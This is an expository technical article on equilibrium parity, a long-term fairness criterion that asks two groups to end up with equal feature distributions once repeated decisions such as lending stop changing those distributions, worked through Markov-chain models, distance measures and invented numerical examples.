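# Equal feature distributions at equilibrium as a criterion of long-term fairness

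## How decisions change the people they judge

Equilibrium parity is a criterion of fairness for institutions that repeatedly judge the same population, such as banks, employers and universities. It requires two groups, one of which started at a disadvantage, to have the same distribution of features once repeated decisions no longer change those distributions. The usual example is a bank that lends by credit score. If a borrower repays, the bank makes a profit and the borrower's score rises; if the borrower defaults, the bank loses money and the score falls. The bank then bases its next round of decisions on the new scores, which its earlier decisions helped produce.

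*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) sets out the example in this form, and theorists still use it. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) keeps nearly all of it, including the simplifying assumption that a refused applicant's score doesn't change. Liu and colleagues concede that a refused credit inquiry may lower a real score, though by much less than a default would.

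The score is a feature, meaning a recorded attribute of a person that the decision uses and that past decisions can change. An attribute such as race or sex divides the population into groups. A group's feature distribution is the share of its members at each score, and the advantaged group is the one that starts with the better distribution. A person is qualified if they would repay a loan from the bank. The score is only evidence of qualification, since some high scorers default and some low scorers would have repaid a loan that the bank never made.

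The policy turns a person's score, and sometimes their group, into a decision or the probability of a decision, and the dynamics govern how scores change from one round to the next. In the lending model of *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023), a person's next score depends on their current score, the decision, whether they can repay and possibly their group, but not on anything earlier. The people need not be the same from round to round. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) gives the example of university admissions, where the applicants change every year and the policy alters the profile of the next set of applicants from each group.

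### Why a gap can last

A bank that considers only its profit can unintentionally keep people from raising their credit scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank gains 1 unit when a loan is repaid and loses 4 when the borrower defaults, while the borrower's score rises by 10 points or falls by 20. The bank breaks even on applicants with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, but borrowers' scores rise on average if their chance is above about 67 per cent. Applicants between those two figures would on average benefit from a loan that would on average lose the bank money. Jabbari and Wang call such people "investment candidates", and in their model the policy that maximises profit in a single round refuses all of them. If the disadvantaged group has more members in that range, more of its members miss the chance to raise their scores.

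Whether a gap between groups lasts depends on the feature distribution each group settles into. Suppose a group of 900 people has two possible scores, high and low (the figures are again invented). The bank lends to everyone with a high score, and 5 per cent of them default and drop to low. It also lends to one in five low scorers, chosen at random. Half of these borrowers repay and rise to high, while the other half default and stay low. If 600 people have high scores and 300 have low ones, 30 fall and 30 rise in every round, so the totals stay at 600 and 300. Such a feature distribution is called an equilibrium, or steady state, because another round of decisions leaves it unchanged even though individuals still move within it.

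The group would reach the same equilibrium from a worse start. With 300 high scorers and 600 low ones, 15 people would fall in the first round and 60 would rise, leaving 345 with high scores, and that number would keep moving towards 600 in later rounds. If the bank lent to only one low scorer in ten, the group would instead settle at 450 high scorers and 450 low ones. If it refused all low scorers, nobody who fell could climb back, and the whole group would end up with low scores. So two groups can each be at equilibrium and still be far apart, and then nothing inside the system will bring them together.

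### Tests of a single round

Most fairness criteria for automated decisions look at one round at a time. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates for both groups. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the qualified members of both groups, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) writes both with an explicit time index. With D for the decision, Y for qualification and S for the group, that paper's demographic parity is

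P(D_t = 1 | S = a) = P(D_t = 1 | S = b),

and its version of equal opportunity is

P(D_t = 1 | Y_t = 1, S = a) = P(D_t = 1 | Y_t = 1, S = b).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because a bank can satisfy demographic parity while choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They describe their test as "oblivious" because it uses only the joint statistics of decisions, outcomes and group membership, not the features themselves. The same is true of demographic parity. Neither formula includes the next round's scores, so a bank can pass either test in every round without anyone checking how the scores are changing.

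A bank usually passes the test by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Liu and colleagues note that group-specific thresholds may face legal challenges but are generally unavoidable for some of these criteria. Adding a second group of 900 to the example shows what such cut-offs can leave unchanged. High scorers in this group default 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, perhaps because they have less in savings when a job ends. The model of Rateike and colleagues allows for such differences between people with the same score. The bank still lends to every high scorer, and it adjusts the share of low scorers it accepts in each group until it passes the test.

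| Test passed in every round | Group | High / low scores | Loans | Would repay | Would repay and get a loan | Fall / rise per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Advantaged | 700 / 200 | 770 | 765 | 700 | 35 / 35 |
| Demographic parity | Disadvantaged | 550 / 350 | 770 | 615 | 550 | 110 / 110 |
| Equal opportunity | Advantaged | 600 / 300 | 660 | 720 | 600 | 30 / 30 |
| Equal opportunity | Disadvantaged | 500 / 400 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 100 / 100 |

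Under demographic parity, the bank makes 770 loans in each group every round. Under equal opportunity, it lends to five sixths of the people in each group who would repay. In both cases it accepts low scorers from the disadvantaged group much more readily, yet the gap between the groups stays the same because as many people rise to a high score as fall from one. Even if both groups began with 600 high scorers, they would drift apart to 700 and 550 if the bank made 770 loans in each.

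The example depends on the unequal default rates. If high scorers in both groups defaulted equally often, the same 770 loans would bring the groups' scores closer together, because the group with fewer high scorers would receive more of its loans at the low end, where a loan can raise a score but cannot lower it. *Dynamic fairness* (2019) reports a similar result from a fuller mathematical model. Without demographic parity, that model has stable equilibria in which one group receives no positive decisions. With demographic parity, it has a single stable equilibrium, in which the groups are equal. A single-round test may therefore close the gap or leave it unchanged, depending on the dynamics, and Liu and colleagues show that it can also lower the disadvantaged group's scores. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) makes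 the modest claim that separate thresholds "may not help narrow the gap" between the two score distributions, which seems right.

Besides unequal default rates, the gap can survive because the tests cover only the people who apply, and past decisions influence who applies. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator from a public data set on adult incomes, with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. In the simulator, approvals encourage further applications from the same group, and members of wealthier groups apply more. They trained one lender to maximise profit, with a penalty for any gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and creditworthy women. The lender met its test early, when the disparity fell to 0.01, and the penalty then stopped affecting its behaviour. But the men had started out wealthier and so applied more. Over the whole run, they filed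 four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person, while the share of women the lender reached in a given period peaked at around 5 to 7 per cent and then fell to 1.8 per cent.

The difference in average wealth between men and women finished at about 1,087 units, against 1,181 for a lender that pursued profit alone, a small change given how much the ten runs varied. When Palit and colleagues penalised the wealth gap itself, it ended at 46.5, and the lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. The simulated people's default risk never changes however rich they become, and their wealth can grow but not shrink, so the simulation has no equilibrium of the kind described above. The results are evidence about the limits of single-round tests more than about equilibrium. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) draws the same lesson from a simpler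 simulated bank, with scores from 1 to 10.

### Where the idea came from

Economists were the first to explain lasting differences between groups as equilibria. Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 founded the theory of statistical discrimination, in which employers who cannot observe a worker's productivity use group membership to estimate it. According to Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), Phelps assumed that the available measures of productivity were noisier for minority workers, whereas Arrow needed no such difference. If employers expect less of a group, its members gain less by acquiring skills, so fewer of them do, which confirms the employers' belief. Coate and Loury define equilibrium as a pair of such self-confirming beliefs, one about each group. They also proved that requiring employers to assign both groups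 to the better jobs at the same rate (demographic parity) sometimes removes the stereotype. The rule can fail because an employer may comply by lowering the standard for one group, which can weaken its members' incentive to acquire skills.

Computer scientists took up the question in 2017 and 2018. Hu and Chen brought the economists' argument to a workshop on fairness in machine learning with *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017). Their longer paper, *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018), developed a model in which a temporary constraint on hiring leads to lasting equality. Liu and colleagues published their lending model, which follows scores through a single round of feedback, the same year. Also in 2018, Mouzannar and colleagues used more general dynamics, with less detail than the labour-market models, to study when policies that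 look only one round ahead lead to long-run equality in qualifications rather than in recorded features.

### Other meanings of long-term fairness

"Long-term fairness" covers several different demands, so a claim to have achieved it means little without specifying which one. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the criteria into families. Some concern effort. Equal recourse, for example, requires that rejected people in each group be equally far from the cut-off on average. Meritocratic criteria forbid an institution to favour a less qualified candidate over a better one, and later versions judge each choice by its long-run reward. A larger family concerns totals over time. The simplest of these, return parity, requires that the groups' expected total rewards differ by no more than a set tolerance, usually with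 later rounds counting for less.

The survey has no separate heading for equal feature distributions at equilibrium, which are easy to confuse with cumulative criteria. Under demographic parity, the bank in the table makes 770 loans to each group in every round. If a loan counts as the reward, return parity holds exactly, but the disadvantaged group still has 150 fewer high scorers. Conversely, two groups may reach the same distribution after decades in which one received far fewer loans. Hu and colleagues make this distinction by basing long-term fairness on the states people end up in rather than the rewards they collect on the way.

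Of the criteria in the survey, the most similar to equilibrium parity is tier balancing, which comes from work on causal models. It requires that a hidden factor, which carries the influence of present decisions into future data, be statistically independent of group membership after a fixed number of rounds, K. Gohar and colleagues regard it as a step towards a general notion of long-term fairness, but one that still needs effective learning algorithms. Equilibrium parity instead concerns features that an institution has on record, and it applies once the system has stopped changing, however many rounds that takes.

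## Stating the criterion: which features, and what counts as equal

Written out in full, equilibrium parity has two parts. Let μ(x | s) be the share of group s with score x, and let P_s(x → k) be the probability, under the bank's policy, that a member of group s moves from score x to score k in the next round. Groups a and b are at equilibrium if

μ(k | s) = Σ_x μ(x | s) · P_s(x → k) for every score k and both groups,

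and they are equal if

μ(x | a) = μ(x | b) for every score x.

Rateike and colleagues set out their lending example this way. Either part can hold without the other. In the earlier example of 770 loans to each group, the groups were unequal at equilibrium, and groups that started out equal became unequal over time.

Some published versions of the criterion don't require the feature distributions to be equal at every score, and some require equality at a time that need not be an equilibrium.

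### Equal averages

The weakest version compares only the groups' mean scores:

|E[x at equilibrium | a] − E[x at equilibrium | b]| = 0.

Yaowei Hu and colleagues state this formula and credit it to an earlier paper by Lily Hu and Chen. Lily Hu and Chen instead equate long-term fairness with "group equality in labor market outcomes", and they prove that both groups have the same reputation from some round onwards. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently produced good outcomes at work. The feature employers see when they first hire is a worker's investment in education, not the group's reputation.

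The criterion of equal average features comes from a later reading of Hu and Chen, so attributing it to them is loose, though not wrong. A group's reputation is its share of good outcomes, which is the mean of a variable that equals 1 for a good outcome and 0 otherwise. Equal reputations are therefore equal means, and because the variable has only two values, equal means also imply equal distributions. This implication fails for a credit score with hundreds of values, where very different distributions can share a mean.

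Jabbari and Wang also compare means, but they allow a tolerance. They call a policy "α-fair" if the groups' mean scores differ by no more than α after the policy has acted. They measure this difference after one round or a set number of rounds, so their definition does not involve equilibrium. They defend the definition by arguing that the chance of repayment rises with the score, so keeping average scores close indirectly keeps average qualification close.

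Two groups can have the same mean score and still receive loans at different rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 600, while half of the other group scores 500 and half scores 700. Both means are 600. A bank with a cut-off of 650 lends to nobody in the first group and to half of the second. If it lowers the cut-off to 550, it lends to everyone in the first group and still to half of the second. Either group can therefore look badly treated, depending on the cut-off, even though their means are equal.

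This arrangement can also last. Suppose that 700 is the top of the scale, that everyone with 700 repays, and that refused applicants keep their scores, as Jabbari and Wang assume. With the cut-off at 650, no score ever changes, so both groups are at equilibrium with equal means.

The argument about qualification depends on the shape of the repayment curve. It holds if the chance of repaying rises in a straight line with score, as it does in Jabbari and Wang's experiments. For example, if the chance is 50 per cent at 500, 75 per cent at 600 and 100 per cent at 700, then 75 per cent of each group would repay. If the chance at 600 is 90 per cent instead, 90 per cent of the first group would repay but only 75 per cent of the second. One of Jabbari and Wang's long-run theorems assumes a curve more like this second one, on which each rise in score after a repaid loan cuts the chance of default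 by at least two thirds. They acknowledge that comparing means captures only average outcomes, and they suggest comparing whole distributions as a stronger requirement.

### Equal shares of qualified people

Mouzannar and colleagues compare qualification instead of scores. With π_t(s) for the share of group s that is qualified in round t, they call a policy "equalizing" if

lim (t → ∞) |π_t(a) − π_t(b)| = 0 for every starting pair π_0(a), π_0(b).

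The criterion is a property of a policy under given dynamics. The gap between the groups' qualified shares has to vanish wherever the groups start, so one population that happens to reach equality is not enough. Neither share has to stabilize, so two groups whose shares rose and fell together forever would meet the definition.

Features matter only indirectly. In the admissions example, an estimator uses an applicant's grades, test scores and letters of recommendation to label the applicant qualified or unqualified, and the model keeps only that label. Half of each group might be qualified even though the qualified members of one group barely meet the threshold and those of the other far exceed it.

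So this version does not fall neatly between equal means and equal distributions in strength. Equal feature distributions guarantee equal shares of qualified people only if people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. In the earlier lending example, 95 per cent of the advantaged group's high scorers repay, against 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group's. If each group has 600 high scorers and 300 low scorers, and half of the low scorers in each would repay, the score distributions are identical, but 720 people in the advantaged group would repay and only 630 in the disadvantaged group.

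Because of such cases, Rateike and colleagues treat qualification as a separate target. They measure a group's qualification as

Q(s) = Σ_x P(repays | x, s) · μ(x | s),

taken at equilibrium, and a policy maker can require |Q(a) − Q(b)| to stay within a tolerance. Someone who wants both kinds of equality has to impose both constraints.

### Equal distributions

For the scores themselves, Rateike and colleagues propose the constraint

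|μ(x | a) − μ(x | b)| ≤ ε for every score x,

again at equilibrium. With ε = 0 this is equilibrium parity in full. A positive ε works well on a coarse scale and badly on a fine one. In their simulations, Rateike and colleagues sort credit scores into four bins. With four bins, a tolerance of 0.01 per bin means that moving 2 per cent of one group to other bins would be enough to match the other group. (The tolerances in their main simulations, 0.01 and 0.026, apply to equal opportunity, not to scores.)

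On a scale of 200 scores, one group might be spread evenly over the bottom hundred and the other over the top hundred. Each score then holds 1 per cent of one group and none of the other, so the groups' shares differ by 0.01 at every score and the groups pass, even though they have no scores in common. Rateike and colleagues warn that continuous or high-dimensional features need more advanced measures of distance.

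Hu and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that people must move along the scale to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For a single feature, Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give a form that is easy to compute. With F_s(x) for the share of group s scoring x or less,

W(a, b) = ∫ |F_a(x) − F_b(x)| dx.

In the example with equal means, everyone in the second group has to move 100 points to reach 600, half up and half down, so the distance is 100. The formula gives the same result because the two cumulative shares differ by one half from 500 to 700. The distance is zero only when the distributions are identical, so requiring a Wasserstein distance of zero is the same as requiring a tolerance of ε = 0 at every score. The choice between the Wasserstein distance and a tolerance matters only when groups are nearly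 equal.

The criterion is less strict about timing than about the distance between distributions. Hu and colleagues define long-term fairness as equal feature distributions "at a long-term state", which they describe as one where historical disadvantages have been rectified and systemic biases removed. Their definition does not require this state to be an equilibrium. In their simulated bank, they measure the distance over a sliding window of the latest 300 applicants. Under their method, it was still falling during the test, so the system had not settled.

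In *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024) compare the groups at one fixed, "sufficiently large" round T, using the distributions that would result if their model made all the decisions up to then. Two groups changing at different speeds could have the same distribution at round T and different ones ten rounds later. A claim of equilibrium parity would also require showing that another round leaves both distributions unchanged.

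*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) describes the comparison at equilibrium as the typical way to measure long-term fairness, but adopts "qualification gain parity" instead, which requires the average expected gain in qualification to be equal across groups. If qualification is a score, and groups that start with means of 650 and 600 both gain 50 points, the policy meets this requirement even though the groups are still 50 points apart. Lear and Zhang had both worked on the earlier definition with Hu, so the same research group has used "long-term fairness" for two incompatible goals.

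### What a small distance guarantees

If two groups have exactly the same distribution of scores, any rule that selects on scores and ignores group membership selects them at the same rate. Real groups never match exactly, so Hu and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits how unequal the selection rates can be when the distance between their distributions is small but not zero.

The result covers rules that respond gradually to the score. Let h(x) be the probability that the bank approves an applicant with score x. The rule h is Lipschitz continuous with constant l if

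|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ l · |x − y| for every pair of scores x and y.

The constant l limits how much the chance of approval can change per point of score. A rule that raises the chance evenly from 0% at a score of 500 to 100% at 700 has l = 1/200, or 0.005, so two applicants whose scores differ by ten points have chances that differ by at most 5 percentage points.

To derive the bound, pair the members of group a with the members of group b so that the average difference in score within pairs is as small as possible. That average is the 1-Wasserstein distance, d. Within a pair with scores x and y, the chances of approval differ by at most l · |x − y|. Averaging over all the pairs gives

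|E[h(x) | a] − E[h(y) | b]| ≤ E|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ l · E|x − y| = l · d.

The left-hand side is the demographic parity gap. With l = 0.005 and a distance of 4 points, the approval rates can differ by at most 2 percentage points. The actual gap can be smaller than the bound. For the group at 600 and the group split between 500 and 700, the bound is 50 percentage points, but the rule just described approves half of each group, so the gap is zero.

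Dwork, Hardt and colleagues had already proved the same inequality in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), where they called the distance "earthmover distance" and sketched the argument from pairs. Hu and colleagues derive the inequality from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem. Dwork and colleagues also showed that some Lipschitz rule reaches the bound whenever no two people are more than one unit apart, so no tighter bound holds in general.

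#### Hard cut-offs

A hard cut-off on a continuous scale is not Lipschitz continuous. The chance of approval jumps from 0 to 1 at 650, so no finite l satisfies the condition. If everyone in one group scores 649.9 and everyone in the other scores 650, the distance is a tenth of a point, yet the bank refuses everyone in the first group and accepts everyone in the second.

This is a serious gap in the guarantee, because lenders have more reason to use cut-offs than any other policy. Jabbari and Wang prove that in a single round the most profitable policy is a cut-off, and that a separate cut-off for each group is the most profitable way to meet their limit on the difference in means, where that limit can be met. If scores are whole numbers, a cut-off technically has a Lipschitz constant, l = 1, but the gap in selection rates is then bounded only by the distance in points. That bound is informative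 if the scale has a few broad steps, like that of Hu and colleagues' simulated bank, and the distance is a small fraction of a step. On a scale with hundreds of points, a distance of 4 would allow any gap.

Part of the guarantee still holds if scores are well spread out. Suppose the scale is continuous and, in one of the groups, the density of scores never exceeds C, measured as a share of members per point. Then the gap at any cut-off is at most √(2 · C · d). The proof replaces the cut-off with a steep but gradual rule and allows for the few people whose scores fall on the slope. With C = 0.005 and a distance d of 4 points, the maximum gap is 20 percentage points, ten times the figure for the gradual rule. Gaunt and Li (2022) establish more general bounds of this kind in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*.

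#### Equal opportunity

The second half of Proposition 1 concerns the gap in approval rates among qualified people, and it needs more assumptions. Let g(x) be the probability that someone with score x is qualified. Hu and colleagues assume that g is the same function for both groups, that it is Lipschitz continuous, and that the same overall share of each group, P(y), is qualified. Among the qualified members of a group, the approval rate is then the group's average of h(x) · g(x), divided by P(y). Since h and g both lie between 0 and 1, their product has a Lipschitz constant of at most l_h + l_g. Applying the earlier bound to the product gives

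equal opportunity gap ≤ (l_h + l_g) / P(y) · d.

If both constants are 0.005, the distance is 4 points and 80 per cent of people are qualified, the gap is at most 5 percentage points. If only 10 per cent are qualified, the bound rises to 40 percentage points, so it guarantees little when few people are qualified.

The assumption of equal qualified shares matters least. If g is the same for both groups, their shares can differ by at most l_g · d even without it, and dropping it only loosens the bound to (l_h + 2 · l_g) / P(y) · d, where P(y) is now the larger of the two shares. The assumption that g is the same for both groups is harder to drop, and it excludes every case in which the two groups repay at different rates at the same score, including the lending example above.

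Both halves of the proposition also require a rule that ignores group membership. Hu and colleagues let their trained policies use group membership, so the proposition does not cover those policies. Hu, Wu and Zhang state this condition explicitly when they restate the result, and acknowledge that their own model may take group membership as an input. The guarantee is best read as a claim about what a bank could do later. Once the scores are close, it could switch to a gradual rule that ignores group membership and nearly satisfy both single-round tests.

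### Choosing groups, features, a distance and a tolerance

Anyone applying the criterion must first decide which groups to compare. The law or the history of a particular injustice will often settle this, but equality between broad groups can hide inequality within them. Dwork and colleagues point out that demographic parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, and the same is true of feature distributions. Suppose a population has two races, and the four subgroups defined by race and sex are the same size. If women of one race and men of the other all have high scores, while everyone else has low ones, the sexes have equal distributions and so do the races. Comparing the subgroups would reveal the difference, but the samples would be smaller and a single policy would have to satisfy more constraints.

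The features should include whatever the decision uses and past decisions can change. A single credit score is the easiest to measure and model. With several features, the criterion has to compare their joint distribution, because two groups can have the same distribution of income and the same distribution of savings even if people with low incomes also lack savings in only one of the groups. Whoever applies the criterion must also say whose features count. Hu and colleagues' sliding window describes recent applicants, who may differ from the group as a whole if past refusals have discouraged some people from applying.

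The choice of distance depends largely on which decision rules the user wants protection against. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives one formula for several common distances. Each distance is the largest difference between a function's averages in the two groups, across all functions in some family. If the functions are decision rules, this difference is a gap in selection rates. Single cut-offs give the Kolmogorov distance, arbitrary sets of accepted scores give the total variation distance, and Lipschitz functions with constant 1 give the 1-Wasserstein distance. The table shows these distances for the earlier example and for a milder one, in which the second group's scores are 599 and 601.

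| Measure | 600 against 500 and 700 | 600 against 599 and 601 | Selection gap it limits, for rules that ignore group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 | Chance of approval rises in a straight line (multiply by the slope) |
| Kolmogorov | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any single cut-off |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | Any rule at all |
| 1-Wasserstein | 100 points | 1 point | Any gradual rule (multiply by l) |

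Only the Wasserstein distance separates the two cases. Its main advantage for steering a system is that it falls as the groups approach each other, whereas total variation stays at 1 until they share some scores. *Everything is Relative* (2021) recommends the Wasserstein distance for comparing groups' outcomes, partly because it yields a matching that shows how to turn one distribution into the other. *Equal Improvability* (2022) instead tracks total variation round by round in simulations where the groups start with different means or different variances. Groups that differ only in variance would pass a test of means from the start.

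A drawback of the Wasserstein distance is that it depends on the units. A bank could shrink it by compressing the score scale, without changing anyone's rank, whereas Gibbs and Su note that the Kolmogorov distance stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. With several features, the user also has to decide how many pounds of income count for as much as a year in work. The Wasserstein distance is also sensitive to extreme values, which hardly matters for a bounded credit score but might for wealth. In an example from *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011), all but one in n members of a population sit at zero and the rest sit at n. As n grows, the total variation distance between this population and one entirely at zero approaches zero, while the Wasserstein distance remains 1.

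The user can then set the tolerance from the largest gap in selection rates they would accept. If that gap is 2 percentage points and the bank uses the gradual rule with l = 0.005, the distance must not exceed 4 points. For a hard cut-off, it is simpler to limit the Kolmogorov distance directly. The tolerance must also allow for chance differences. A window of 300 applicants holds only about 150 from each of two equally large groups, and two samples of that size from the same population will typically differ by about 10 percentage points at the worst cut-off on a fine scale.

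A tolerance chosen to make a theorem work may be very loose. Jabbari and Wang prove that fairness costs the bank little in the long run, but one version of the result requires the tolerance, α, to be larger than the contribution to a group's mean score from people too risky for any loan. If those people make up a third of a group and their scores average 30 on a 100-point scale, they contribute 10 points to the mean. α must then be more than 10 points, so a 10-point gap between the groups' means would count as fair.

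## Modelling the feedback and checking that an equilibrium exists

A tolerance is useful only if the system has an equilibrium to apply it to. Anyone who uses the criterion must therefore model how decisions change features and show that each group's feature distribution settles under that model. Papers on long-term fairness use "equilibrium" in three senses, and a proof about one may not apply to the others.

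### Three senses of equilibrium

Equilibrium parity concerns the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. In the lending model of Rateike and colleagues, the states are credit scores, and a stationary distribution is an equilibrium in the sense used so far.

Other authors track one number per group, such as its mean score or the share of its members who are qualified. A map turns this round's numbers into the next round's, and an equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of numbers that the map leaves unchanged. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* uses this definition. A constant mean does not guarantee a constant distribution, because very different distributions can have the same mean. This problem does not arise in that paper's model, which assumes that the feature distributions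 of a group's qualified and unqualified members each stay fixed. The share of qualified members therefore determines the group's overall feature distribution.

An equilibrium defined by averages also leaves out chance. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models college admissions over many generations and defines equilibrium by the expected share of high achievers in each group. Two identical groups have equal shares at that equilibrium, but their actual shares keep fluctuating around it. In simulations with places for a tenth of the population and about ten members per group, the largest gap between the groups over 100 rounds was typically close to the maximum, where one group has all the high achievers. With about 100 members per group, the largest gap was still roughly half that size.

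In economics, equilibrium usually means that everyone is making their best response to everyone else. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend Coate and Loury's model in this way to employers who see many features instead of one score. People pay to become qualified if the reward justifies the cost, so the qualified share of group s is

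π_s = G(w · (TPR_s − FPR_s)),

where w is the value of being accepted, TPR_s and FPR_s are the acceptance rates of qualified and unqualified members, and G(c) is the share of people whose cost is below c. The employer then chooses the most profitable test for those shares. The system is at equilibrium when the employer's best test leads people to produce the same shares again.

In the extreme case of Coate and Loury's self-confirming beliefs, nobody in a group qualifies. *Ban The Box?* (2022) finds equilibria of this kind in a hiring game. It also proves that when there are several equilibria in which some workers qualify, the employer and the workers prefer the same one, so they can remain in an equilibrium that is worse for both sides.

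A stationary distribution, by contrast, can exist while the bank is dissatisfied with its policy. If the bank finds a more profitable policy and switches to it, the distribution will start changing again. Anyone claiming equilibrium parity therefore has to specify whether the policy stays fixed and, if not, how the bank revises it.

### The smallest model

The smallest useful model has two states, qualified and unqualified. Let q_t be the share of a group that is qualified in round t. Qualified people stay qualified with probability r, and unqualified people become qualified with probability u. The next round's share is therefore

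q_{t+1} = r · q_t + u · (1 − q_t) = u + (r − u) · q_t.

At equilibrium the share reproduces itself. Writing q* for both q_t and q_{t+1} and solving gives

q* = u / (1 − r + u).

Subtracting q* = u + (r − u) · q* from the equation for q_{t+1} shows how the group approaches it:

q_{t+1} − q* = (r − u) · (q_t − q*).

Each round multiplies the distance to equilibrium by r − u. Suppose r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, and 30 per cent of the group is qualified at the start. The share rises to 0.41, then 0.487, then 0.541, and settles at 0.2/0.3, or about 0.667. The distance shrinks by 30 per cent per round, so the group is within one percentage point of equilibrium after 11 rounds. A group that started with 95 per cent qualified would fall to the same share.

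The earlier example with high and low credit scores is the same model with different labels. It has r = 0.95 and u = 0.1, so the formula gives its equilibrium of 600 high scorers out of 900.

The bank's policy affects r and u through the people it accepts. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* uses four probabilities for each group. T₁₁ and T₁₀ are the chances that a qualified person remains qualified after being accepted or rejected, and T₀₁ and T₀₀ are the chances that an unqualified person becomes qualified after the same two decisions. If the policy accepts a share A₁ of the qualified and A₀ of the unqualified, then

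r = A₁ · T₁₁ + (1 − A₁) · T₁₀ and u = A₀ · T₀₁ + (1 − A₀) · T₀₀.

Accepting more people can raise or lower r and u. Acceptance may give people resources that help them qualify, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect, or it may weaken their reason to make an effort, the "lack of motivation" effect.

Two systems can share an equilibrium but approach it at different speeds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a machine that is in good condition two thirds of the time in the long run. The equilibrium is again 0.667, but the distance to it halves in every round instead of shrinking by 30 per cent.

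### When every start leads to the same equilibrium

With more than two scores, the Markov convergence theorem replaces this calculation. It states that an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from every starting distribution.

A chain is irreducible if people can get from any state to any other, directly or through intermediate states. The two-state model is not irreducible when r = 1 and u = 0, because nobody ever changes state. Every distribution is then an equilibrium. If one group starts with 70 per cent qualified and the other with 30 per cent, the 40-point gap is permanent.

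A chain is periodic if people can return to their starting state only after a number of rounds that is a multiple of some fixed number greater than one, such as two, and aperiodic otherwise. With r = 0 and u = 1, everyone switches between qualified and unqualified each round, so a group whose qualified share starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. The chain is irreducible and has a single equilibrium at one half, but because r − u is −1, a group that starts anywhere else never gets closer to it.

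Averages over time can hide the absence of an equilibrium. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) defines "equal impact" as every person having the same average outcome in the long run, whatever the starting conditions. People who alternate forever between qualified and unqualified all average one half, so they would meet that definition even though the group never settles. The paper then looks for conditions under which the system converges to the same distribution from any start, which would exclude this case.

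The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the earlier bank refused all low scorers, u was 0 and the chain was not irreducible, yet every group still ended up with low scores. Rateike and colleagues state the theorem for any discrete set of states, but the restriction to a finite number matters because an infinite set needs the further condition that a stationary distribution exists. On a scale of wealth with no maximum, for example, everyone might grow richer for ever, and there would then be no stationary distribution.

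For a finite scale, a computer can check both conditions from the transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from any score to any other or staying put. With n scores, the chain is irreducible if every entry in the sum of the first n powers of the matrix is greater than zero. Rateike and colleagues print this condition as "greater than or equal to zero", but every transition matrix satisfies that, so the inequality has to be strict. For aperiodicity, they require that people at every score have some chance of keeping it, but in an irreducible chain one such score is enough.

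These checks apply to each group separately. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that an attribute such as race persists from round to round and affects everything else, so the process is a standard Markov process only within a group. A single chain for the whole population cannot be irreducible, because nobody moves between groups.

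### Policies that react to the group

The theorem requires the transition probabilities to stay the same, which they do if a given score always brings the same chance of a loan. But many institutions revise their policies as the population changes. If a bank retrains its model every year, or an employer becomes more cautious about a group after a few bad hires, then r and u depend on the group's present share:

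q_{t+1} = r(q_t) · q_t + u(q_t) · (1 − q_t).

The graph of next round's share against this round's has an equilibrium wherever it crosses the diagonal q_{t+1} = q_t. With constant r and u, the graph is a straight line, which normally crosses the diagonal once. When r and u vary with q_t, the graph is generally a curve and can cross the diagonal several times.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank lends freely to a group when at least half of its members are qualified, which gives r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, and lends cautiously otherwise, which gives r = 0.8 and u = 0.05. A group that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.667, while one that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Although both groups respond to loans in the same way, the initial ten-point difference becomes a permanent gap of about 47 points.

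A policy that reacts in the opposite direction may leave no equilibrium. Suppose a support programme produces the higher pair of probabilities but closes whenever at least half of the group is qualified and reopens when the share drops below half. A qualified share that starts at 0.3 rises to 0.541, falls to 0.456 when the programme closes, rises to 0.519 when it reopens, falls again to 0.439, and never settles.

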